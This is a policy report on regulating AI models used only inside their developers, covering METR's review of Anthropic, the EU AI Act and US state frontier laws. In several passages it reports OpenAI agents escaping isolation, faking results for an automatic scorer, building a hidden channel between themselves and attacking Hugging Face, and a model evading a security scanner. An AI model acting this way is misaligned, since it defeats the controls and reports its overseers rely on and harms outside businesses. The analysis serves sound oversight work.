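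These positions are closer than the headlines suggest. An early warning threshold is supposed to come before serious danger, so a model can cross it while the risk of catastrophe remains low. The two assessments also concern different dates. METR's formal review assessed the models as of mid-July, whereas Cotra wrote in November about evidence through the end of October. By then Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4.

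METR's estimates are uncertain enough to affect whether AI's contribution counts as dramatic. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase in pace, then at an overall speed-up of 1.3 it adds about a quarter of the old pace, which few people would call dramatic. At a speed-up of 3, it adds 1.6 times the old pace, which few would deny is dramatic. At METR's central estimate of a doubling, it adds 0.8 times the old pace, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is dramatic.

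Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, covering how fast it is progressing and where it stands against the policy. He also promised new safety and security measures. The analysis could clarify what Anthropic believes, but the company would still be assessing itself, since it wrote the threshold, holds the evidence and decides whether a model has crossed it.

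thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. These specialists follow AI companies closely. But McCandlish says Anthropic started the project because it expected the acceleration to continue. thezvi argues that outsiders should have believed the companies, which had been saying publicly for months that progress was speeding up. But the companies were raising money, so outsiders had good reason to discount such statements, at least until someone independent had examined the data.

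### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and METR could disclose the removals and state whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. The published version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

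Anthropic says it removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish added that the material was commercially sensitive. He said that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said the company was still weighing the advantages and disadvantages.

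The argument has some merit, because experiments by Khatri and colleagues showed that one change to a training recipe can raise the performance a model eventually reaches. A description of which changes worked at Anthropic would therefore help its rivals. But this is a better reason for hiding the causes of the acceleration than for hiding its size. NDTV reports that the redactions also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning might reveal where Anthropic had made its discoveries, but a wider set of overall estimates would reveal much less.

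Critics can also cite Anthropic's own statement, made when it published the automation index in September, that AI developers should do everything possible to narrow the gap between what they know and what the public knows. Seven weeks later, METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Even if the public trusts METR's honesty, other experts, who can't see the evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

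OpenAI, by contrast, published figures for how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time, called on other companies to do the same, and proposed using the measure to pace development, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and lower values are better. Publishing it shows how fast pretraining is improving without revealing the methods behind the improvement. But it misses gains from reinforcement learning, which were large in DeepSeek's case, so a company could look slow by this measure while its finished models were improving rapidly.

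A more limited solution would be to let a few more people read the full report. thezvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic's information. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality, or a second group of outside experts, could check METR's reasoning without giving competitors the roadmap. The public would still have to rely on others' judgement, but no longer on METR's alone.

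### What embedded evaluators could add

In September Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. McCandlish says METR's study began well before that commitment and is separate from it, but calls the study a good example of why such evaluators are useful, since reviewers get a clearer picture with more access.

The main improvement would be to keep an evaluator inside the company continuously. METR's study ended on 29 October, and its conclusions started to go out of date as soon as Anthropic trained another model. An embedded evaluator could examine a new checkpoint before staff across the company began to use it, and keep watching while they did. Anthropic's reviewers had 24 hours with Mythos Preview, and the worst incidents came later. An embedded evaluator could have seen both the review and the incidents, and could have reported on them before the public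 announcement if the terms allowed it.

Evaluators could also test whether a company can predict its own progress. METR has already seen Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results. An evaluator could record such forecasts before a training run and compare them with the scores afterwards, which would give outsiders the evidence they lacked for Mythos Preview. The evaluator could publish the size of the error without describing the training method.

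If Anthropic can redact whatever an embedded evaluator writes, the public may learn little more than it did from METR, even if the evaluator knows a great deal. An evaluator who stays for years may also become reluctant to upset colleagues or risk losing access. A list, agreed in advance, of figures the evaluator may always publish would reduce these problems, as would a right to tell a government body about serious concerns without asking the company first.

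Anthropic's evaluators would also see only Anthropic, so their study couldn't show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind is accelerating at a similar rate. A company that feared the answer could decline to invite evaluators. In late 2025, METR (2025) proposed to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. The study of Anthropic comes close to the first part of that proposal.

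## The EU AI Act and models used only in-house

METR could study Anthropic's unreleased models only because the company invited it. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, test it and fine the developer, but only if the Act covers that model. The Act doesn't mention internal deployment, so whether it covers a model used only by the developer's own staff depends on a few definitions based on EU product law and on one recital, a passage in the preamble that explains the articles.

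### Models, systems and two legal events

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is essentially the trained weights, while a system combines one or more models with an interface, software, hardware and often tools. For example, weights stored on a server are a model, and a coding assistant that runs those weights, reads the company's code and executes commands is a system.

Under the Act, "placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to its first user or "for own use in the Union". A company that sells access to a model in Europe places it on the market, while one that builds an assistant for its own staff in Paris puts a system into service.

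Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers who place an AI system on the market or put it into service. For general-purpose models, the article lists only placing on the market. Most of the dispute about internal use comes from this omission, because the duties written for the most powerful AI apply to models. These duties are strictest for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

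### The route to coverage

The most detailed case for coverage comes from Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research. It combines three provisions:

1. A company connects its new model to code, tools and computing power so that staff can work with it. The result is an AI system.
2. The company gives staff in the EU access. Under Article 3(11), supplying a system for the company's own use in the Union counts as putting it into service. The Act doesn't define "supply", but other EU product laws use the word for making something available.
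3. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that put systems into service in the EU, wherever the provider is based.
4. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
5. The provider therefore has to meet the duties for general-purpose models, including those for systemic risk if the model is powerful enough.

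The first step is easy to satisfy, because a model with no tools or permissions is of little use for research. The fourth matters most, because it turns an in-house tool into a marketed model. Pistillo also argues that the opposite reading would have odd results, because the Act would cover in-house systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable general-purpose ones.

Two other provisions could bring in-house systems within the Act. Article 2(1)(b) covers organisations in the EU that use a system under their authority, and Article 2(1)(c) covers companies outside the EU when someone uses a system's output in the EU. Neither mentions general-purpose models. The Act's heaviest duties for systems concern high-risk uses such as recruitment, and writing research code is not obviously one of them. These provisions could therefore cover a company but give it few duties.

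### The strongest argument against coverage

Article 2(1)(a) covers "placing on the market" and "putting into service" for systems, but the same sentence mentions only "placing on the market" for models. A court could reasonably assume that the legislators intended the difference. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) supports this reading, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On this view, the fourth step relies on a recital for something the article omits.

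Pistillo replies that the EU's Court of Justice allows a recital to clarify a rule. But he rejects a broad reading of Recital 109, arguing that a recital can't override an article. Opponents could raise the same objection to his use of Recital 97, though it would have less force there, since explaining what counts as market placement is not the same as contradicting an article.

Under an exception in Recital 97, the duties for models should also "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. "In any case" suggests that the exception still applies even after the company has built the model into a system. Pistillo quotes the exception in a footnote but doesn't work out how it affects his argument. He also cites the Commission to support a broad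 reading of market placement, but quotes only "used for internal processes" and leaves out the conditions that follow.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list nine examples of placing a model on the market. The last is using a model internally, if the process is essential to what the company supplies to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Weil, a law firm, says the Act generally does not apply to purely internal use, with the same two exceptions. The break-in at Hugging Face prompted Andrš to warn companies against assuming that they were exempt.

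Weil and Andrš differ mainly in emphasis, since a model can be outside the Act's scope in general but still covered when a company depends on it. Pistillo reads the Act more broadly than the Commission does. In his reading, coverage begins when staff in the EU get access and could include an office assistant that summarises meetings, which the Commission's test would probably exclude.

For AI developers, much depends on how "essential" is read. On a narrow reading, a process is essential only if the company could not provide its product without it. A developer whose engineers could write the training code themselves would escape the rules. On a broader reading, a process is essential if the company relies on it in practice. Anthropic, whose models write most of its code, would find it hard to call that work incidental. The European Commission doesn't choose between these readings and asks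 for a case-by-case assessment. The broader reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because a flaw that an in-house model introduces into training can reach customers in the next product even if a person could have written the same code.

### Whether building the next model is scientific research

Article 2(6) excludes from the Act systems and models, including their output, that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". An AI company might argue that this exclusion covers a model that designs experiments and writes training code.

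The argument has two weaknesses. First, the exclusion covers only models that a company developed specifically for science and uses for nothing else, so it does not cover a general-purpose model that staff also use for accounting or customer software. Recital 25 adds that other systems used for research remain subject to the Act. Second, the recital distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and work on a model that a company intends to sell looks product-oriented.

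The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up or improving a production process. By analogy, training small models to misbehave in order to study the failure would be scientific research, while improving a reinforcement-learning pipeline or using processors more efficiently would be product-oriented.

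Scale is the weaker part of this comparison, because the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and scientific, and an AI model might one day support research on that scale. A company could also cite the EU's data protection regulation, which counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific research, but that definition was written for personal data and should count for less than the AI Act's own distinction between science and product development.

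Purpose is a better test, though some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a company trains a model only to explore theories of learning. The model discovers a new training method, and two years later the company uses the method in a commercial product. The original work may have been scientific even though it proved profitable. That is much harder to argue if the company had assigned the model to improve its next product from the start. OpenAI's prototype in the Hugging Face incident falls somewhere between these examples. The company never meant to release it, but research on a prototype can still serve later products.

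A developer might also build a system around an ordinary general-purpose model solely for scientific work. Because Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, the system might be exempt while the model inside it is not. Pistillo leaves that question open.

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development of a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) separately covers models built to do scientific work. The Article 2(8) exclusion ends when staff start to rely on a system if internal use counts as putting it into service, but it could last for the whole in-house phase if only market placement counts for a model.

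The boundary is unclear even on Pistillo's reading. An early version of Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of his memorandum, placed both pretraining and post-training outside the Act. In a later version, Apollo Research writes that the scope of the excluded work "remains to be defined". The change matters when reinforcement learning continues after staff have received a first checkpoint. If all post-training counted as excluded development, many of the changes that make an assessment out of date would be exempt.

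### A new model in a California office

A hypothetical developer sells an older model in the EU. Its engineers in California use a newer, more capable model to write training code for a third model, which the company plans to sell in Europe next year. Nobody in the EU has access to the newer model or sees its output.

The older model is clearly within the Act. For the new one, Pistillo's route fails at the second step, because the company's own use does not take place in the Union. Giving one engineer in Dublin access might change that, although Pistillo notes that the meaning of "in the Union" is unclear. Sending the code to a team in Paris could bring the system within Article 2(1)(c), but would not obviously trigger the duties for models. It is harder still to argue that Europeans use the new model's output when they use a third model trained with its code.

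The Commission's example of essential internal processes provides another argument for applying the Act to models used only in-house. The other eight examples refer to the EU market, but this one mentions the EU only in connection with people's rights, so it could cover work done in California on a product for European customers. But the Commission also writes that the examples follow the Act's definitions, which require supply on the EU market. The territorial limit probably still applies, so the argument for coverage is weak if the new model is legally separate from the older one.

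A new model used only in-house may not count as separate from the older one that the company already has on the EU market. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pretraining run, and treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after the model is placed on the market. If the company made its new model by giving the older one more reinforcement learning, both are versions of one model that is already on the EU market. The duty to assess systemic risk continues throughout that model's development and use, so it arguably covers the in-house version in California. DeepSeek's published scores show how much a model can improve without a new pretraining run.

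The table assumes that the older model exceeds the threshold for systemic risk, that it went on sale after the duties began in August 2025, and that the company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Duty | Older model | New version from the same pretraining run | New model from a separate run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation current | Clearly applies | Arguably applies | Probably does not apply |
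| Assess and reduce systemic risk | Clearly applies | Arguably applies | Weak case, through "essential" internal processes |
| Report serious incidents | Clearly applies | Arguably applies | Weak case, for the same reason |
| Notify the Commission of a model above the threshold | Clearly applies | Earlier notice probably suffices | Does not apply without a plan for the EU market |
| Submit a detailed report under the code | Clearly applies | An update arguably applies after a material change | Does not apply before EU market placement |

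The European Commission could know that the third model was coming while engineers in California were still preparing its training code. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and the Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the large pretraining run starts. But the notice mainly covers the amount of compute and how the company estimated it. The company would have to describe the model's expected abilities only if it argued that the model posed no systemic risk.

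Some duties begin well before release for models headed for the EU market. The gap in coverage is widest for a model that a company trains separately, keeps abroad and never plans to sell. A developer could stay in that gap by denying its European staff access to the model, but this would not make the model safer. An agent that escapes from a computer in California can attack a European server as easily as one that escapes in Dublin.

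### What the code of practice adds

The code of practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's general duties into specific measures. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that declines has to demonstrate compliance another way. The code can't extend the Act to more models, but once the Act covers a model, several of the code's measures apply to its use inside the company.

Under Measure 1.2, companies assess systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle. Measure 4.2 allows them to proceed with developing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Companies send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to Pistillo, these reports must describe how a model has contributed to developing other models and outline how the company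 expects to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. The AI Office might learn something about the California model from a report on the older one, if the company were using either model to improve the other.

Kwon and Casper point out that the code ties these detailed reports to placing a model on the market. For a model that stays in-house, officials would mainly see the company's general safety framework, which describes its procedures but not what the model can do. The company also defines its own risk tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable. It could classify its offices as low-risk because it trusts the people who work there, although OpenAI's worst incidents occurred in its own tests.

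Measure 7.6 requires an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains new tools or uses more computing power to answer. A company must act when it has reasonable grounds to believe such changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety case. The company makes that judgement itself, so a series of small changes can go unreviewed.

Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks at its last assessment, and the company treats a rise of 5 percentage points as material. Ten weekly updates then add 3 points each. If the company compares each version with the previous week's, no change reaches 5 points, and the score rises to 70 per cent without a review. The company would instead carry out a review after every second update, five in all, if it compared each version with the last one it assessed.

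The code's wording favours the second method, because the safety case describes the version that the company assessed. The Commission also expects fuller assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions, which would limit the drift. But the effects of new tools are harder to add up than changes in test scores. A company might give a model access to the internal code in March, permission to start training runs in April and a channel to other agents in May. Each change could seem minor alone, but together they let a group of agents alter the training of their successors. Companies can also split one assessed model into several slightly different variants. Requiring companies to compare each model with the last assessed version, and to count permissions as well as scores, would close much of this gap, though officials would still need a way to check the companies' figures.

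Serious-incident reports are a second safeguard, and they don't depend on release if the Act covers the model. The European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its infrastructure as serious incidents, including cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights. The July 2026 intrusion into OpenAI's research systems fits that description quite well. Whether an attack by a model on another company fits is less clear, though it could qualify separately if it seriously damaged property or disrupted critical infrastructure. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was also a prototype under test, so Article 2(8) might have excluded it from the Act altogether.

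### Enforcement and the unsettled question

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only a year later, three weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. It can now request information, evaluate models, require a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An order to reduce risks could affect a model's internal use, but withdrawal from the market would have little effect on a model that was never on sale.

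The European Commission's position on essential internal processes, most recently stated in its *General FAQ*, doesn't settle the law, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. On 16 September 2026, six weeks after the enforcement powers began, Andrš still treated coverage of in-house models as an open question.

A company might bring the issue to court by challenging a fine or a demand for information, but a judgment could take years, during which several generations of models would be developed and replaced. The Commission could act sooner by revising its guidelines, which it has promised to do when necessary. It could state whether writing training code for the next commercial model is an "essential" process, and whether it matters that the work takes place outside the EU. The answers would not bind the court,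 but companies would have reason to follow them because the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

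## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois explicitly address internal use, unlike the EU's AI Act. All three require a large developer to plan for the risks of using its own models in-house and to report on those risks to state officials, even if it never releases the models. But the company decides most of what the plans and reports contain, and the public sees only the plans.

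The three laws are California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, known as SB 315. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine treats them as versions of one template in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only California's is in force so far, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Illinois's takes effect the same day (Latham & Watkins, 2026), but some of its duties start a year later.

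| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting incidents | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025, since amended | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | Every year |

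### Which models and developers count

New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and California's law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), have nearly identical definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

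Suppose a company pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. If reinforcement learning adds 3.75 per cent, as in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, the total is about 9.3 × 10²⁵ and the model stays below the threshold. If it adds 20 per cent, the total is 1.08 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model while it is still inside the company. Counting reinforcement learning closes an obvious loophole, but the total is still a poor guide to how much the model has improved, since DeepSeek's small addition produced large gains. The definitions also do not mention the computing power that a larger model uses to write training examples for a smaller one, although this can extend what the smaller model can do.

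A company becomes a "frontier developer" under SB 53 or the RAISE Act when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, even if the model is never finished. Most of the duties on internal use apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. These duties depend on the company's status, which in turn depends partly on the size of a model.

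The revenue test leaves out an important kind of company, one with a lot of investment but little revenue. A start-up could raise $10 billion from investors, train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and use it only for its own research. Because investment isn't revenue, the start-up would not have to publish a plan or report regularly on internal use, unless an affiliate had enough revenue. It would have to report the most serious incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers. Such a company would have an extreme form of the incentives that Stix and colleagues described, yet most of the rules would not apply to it.

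### Duties at release and before it

| Duty | When it begins | Who owes it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on a model | At release or before | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public |
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | When the developer qualifies as large (from 2028 in Illinois) | Large developers | The public |
| Review before extensive internal use | Before that use, in the way the framework describes | Large developers | The company |
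| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Large developers | State officials, in confidence |
| Report of a critical safety incident | After discovery | All frontier developers | State officials, in confidence |

Illinois, California and New York share a definition of "deploy" that requires giving a third party access to the model. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count, so Anthropic could send Mythos Preview to government testers without having to publish a report. When a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and any role for outside evaluators. A developer can meet these requirements with an ordinary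 system card.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it.

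The framework is the main document that covers internal use. It must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". The company must follow its framework.

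None of these provisions directly requires a company to test a model before giving it to staff. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview took place almost two months after SB 53 took effect. A company could satisfy the law's wording by committing in its framework to either a 24-hour review or a month of tests.

The regular summaries can also arrive late. If a company had sent one on 15 February 2026 and the next on 15 May, officials might have heard about a model that staff received on 24 February as much as 80 days later. For Mythos Preview, that would have been more than five weeks after the public announcement. California lets the company choose a different "reasonable" schedule by informing the state in writing, while New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement.

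The duty is also only to summarise "any assessment" that the company makes, so a company that made none would have nothing to send. In California, the company's framework should prevent this, because the framework must describe how the company assesses internal-use risk. In Illinois, the duty to send summaries appears to begin a year before the duty to have a framework, although this gap would make little difference to a company that already complies with California's law.

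New York's RAISE Act is also limited to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A company with no staff or computers in New York could therefore use a model in-house without coming under the law until it released the model to New Yorkers.

### What companies decide for themselves

None of the laws defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how closely they integrate it with company systems or how far they rely on its output. OpenAI gave its withdrawn long-running model to a limited group of employees, which was hardly extensive use by headcount, but the model could work for hours and get out of a restricted environment. A definition based on permissions would fit such a case better than one based on the number of users.

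However, the uncertainty affects less of the law than Kwon and Casper suggest. "Extensively" qualifies only the review before internal use. The requirements to manage internal-use risk and to send summaries refer to internal use without any qualifier, so a company couldn't avoid them by limiting access to a small team.

Companies also decide which changes to a model matter. A developer must explain in its framework how it determines that it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures, but those disclosures are the public reports due at release. For a model that stays in-house, no provision requires another assessment after a specified amount of retraining, a specified rise in test scores or the grant of a new permission. AISI got different results for two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which suggests how much an early assessment could miss.

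Thomas Woodside, co-founder of Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, told Transformer that nothing in the laws requires companies' safety practices to "meet any minimum bar for quality". A company must follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but these rules discourage precise promises. A developer that stops testing after five days has broken the law if it promised two weeks, but has probably complied if it promised "appropriate" testing.

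California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can impose up to $3 million for violations after the first. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue, whereas the EU's AI Act allows fines of at least 3 per cent.

New York is the most likely of the three states to raise the standard without a new law. It requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each risk, while California and Illinois require only a description of the company's approach. Transformer reports that New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to issue regulations, which might specify what companies must include in their reports.

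### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

Mackenzie Arnold, who works on AI law and policy, wrote after the break-in that it didn't seem to qualify as a reportable incident under any of the three laws. In the post, which Transformer quotes, he argued that the bar is so high that "almost nothing qualifies". The laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, which an event can meet in any of four ways, so his claim can be checked.

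| Type of critical safety incident | What happened in July 2026 | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, causing death or bodily injury | Agents copied code and reached internal data, with no reported injuries | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The known damage was far below the legal threshold | Almost certainly not |
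| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, with no reported injuries | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents escaped their restrictions, and some tried out faked results | Arguable |

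The fourth alternative is the only one that doesn't require physical injury or catastrophic harm. OpenAI could have argued that it still didn't cover the agents' conduct. The agents aimed their faked results mainly at an automatic scorer, which measures success and isn't obviously a control. They did subvert a control when they escaped from isolation, but breaking through a barrier doesn't necessarily involve deceit. A regulator could reply that the agents had in substance deceived OpenAI by disguising their cheating and building a hidden channel between themselves.

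The exception for tests would probably not have helped OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of specified programs, not deception of the company running the test. An attack by about 700 agents on a real business is also decent evidence of increased risk. Assuming the research prototype had passed the compute threshold, OpenAI would have had grounds to report the incident and a respectable defence for not reporting it, so Arnold's hedge, "seemingly", is about right.

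OpenAI's withdrawn model evaded a security scanner and told the user that it was doing so. Because the model was open about it, the definition's wording would, strangely, cover that episode less easily than a smaller breach that a less capable model lied about.

Legislators chose this high threshold. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, records that amendments had limited certain categories of incident to those that actually caused harm. If loss of control was one of those categories, the earlier text would clearly have covered the break-in. The enacted law also includes a finding that incident reports help to monitor effects "post-deployment", although it requires a report to state whether the incident involved internal use.

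The definition of an incident matters most for the earlier warnings, because OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself well within New York's limit of 72 hours after discovering its role. If the agents' unauthorised messages, which responders found on 27 June, had counted as an incident, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the attack. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, when the attack was already under way.

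Companies could reasonably object that a lower bar would flood officials with trivial cases. Human reviewers at Anthropic see about 50 high-priority cases a week, or about 2,600 a year from one developer. A narrower rule could require a report whenever an agent gains access to the internet or to another organisation's systems without permission. That rule would have applied in late May, when OpenAI's agents had done both and one of the company's teams had noticed some of the internet access. Officials in California could not have ordered the tests to stop, but with a duty to report, senior staff at OpenAI might have learned of the matter six weeks before the attack.

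### How the summaries became confidential

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish their risk assessments of models used internally. According to Transformer, companies fiercely opposed this requirement, and legislators dropped it during negotiations. The committee's September analysis lists its removal among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Other changes removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

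Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group were still listed as opponents after the amendments, but the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

The legislature justified the secrecy in SB 53 itself, finding that reports on internal use might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident if it became public. This is a fair concern about a report that describes, for example, which systems a company's monitors don't cover, but a weaker reason for hiding a statement that staff are using a model with strong hacking abilities. The same law lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, provided they describe and justify the redactions. Legislators could have applied that rule to the internal-use summaries. Anthropic's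 heavy redactions to METR's report suggest that companies would remove a great deal, but METR could still publish its main conclusions.

The summaries now go to the California governor's Office of Emergency Services. Transformer reports that a single AI Science Advisor there reviews them. If a summary described something alarming, the adviser could alert the attorney general, but neither the office nor the governor could force the company to change anything. Woodside said there was "no way to know from the outside" what companies had written.

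The information may not be shared widely within government either. Kwon and Casper describe both SB 53 and the RAISE Act as allowing officials to pass reports to other agencies, but California's provision lists incident reports and employee reports, not the summaries of internal-use risk. California's emergency office must also restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. Illinois's provision covers only incident reports. New York expressly allows its office to share the summaries with other government bodies, so state officials could consult federal specialists about a worrying summary.

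### What a useful report would contain

The laws don't specify what these summaries should contain, so two groups of researchers have tried to do so. Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), designed a single report that companies could use for California, New York and the EU's code of practice. They didn't design it for Illinois, but the Illinois law's wording is so close to California's that the same report would probably work there too.

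They would require reports after certain events as well as on a regular schedule. The developer would have to argue, in its report on each substantially more capable or riskier internal model, that the model was safe enough for internal use. To limit the work, a report could generally focus on the most capable or most dangerous internal model.

According to the report, harm becomes possible when three risk factors are present together and at least one of two threats, one of which is a malicious insider, acts on them. The report gives indicators for each of the six pairings of a threat with a risk factor. This structure should make a company's report easier to check, because a company that could show that one factor was absent would have a complete argument for safety, and an official would know which claim to test. Summaries under the current laws need no such structure and could state only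 that the company considers the risk low.

In their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Charnock and colleagues start from the information itself and also consider how to reduce the harm that disclosing it could do. The events of 2026 suggest possible entries for each of their four categories.

| Category | Possible entry | Main danger in publishing it |
|---|---|---|
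| Capabilities | The model completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts | Thieves learn that the weights are worth stealing |
| Usage | Staff run thousands of agents, some of which can start training runs | Rivals learn about the company's research methods |
| Safety mitigations | Monitors cover most internal coding but no hacking tests | Attackers learn where to avoid detection |
| Governance | On-call staff may let a test continue after an alert | Little, apart from embarrassment |

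The last two entries resemble OpenAI's position before the Hugging Face break-in. If a form had required the company to list what its monitors covered, its own managers, as well as officials, might have noticed the gap.

The trade-secret objection is strongest against disclosing usage and the methods behind a capability, and hardly applies to governance. A company can state who may stop a dangerous test without giving its rivals anything useful. Companies can also give different readers different amounts of detail. Maheshwari and colleagues would send their indicators of insider threat mainly to regulators, in confidence, and leave them out of public summaries, because a dishonest employee could use them to find the weakest control.

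An office that holds detailed confidential reports from several developers becomes an attractive target for spies. Kwon and Casper write that trusted intermediaries need secure premises, qualified staff and careful procedures. They also point out that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle comparable secrets. Those regulators have far more staff than one science adviser, so the comparison supports funding the state offices better more than sending them sensitive files now.

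### Checking what companies report

Critics of the laws and companies worried about red tape both complain that the reports create work but nobody checks them. Kwon and Casper propose that companies submit the underlying test data and methods with their summaries. They also suggest minimum criteria for an adequate assessment and a procedure for escalating the most serious findings. These changes would add paperwork but make each report more useful. METR found Anthropic's reasoning about one risk inadequate after reading a detailed report, and could not have found those faults from the conclusion alone.

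Illinois requires an annual independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two laws. California had also considered annual audits. An earlier edition of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analysis describes audits that would have begun in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The Illinois audits begin two years earlier, in 2028.

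Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must get all reasonably necessary material, unredacted, but the developer can require the auditor to read it on site and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state.

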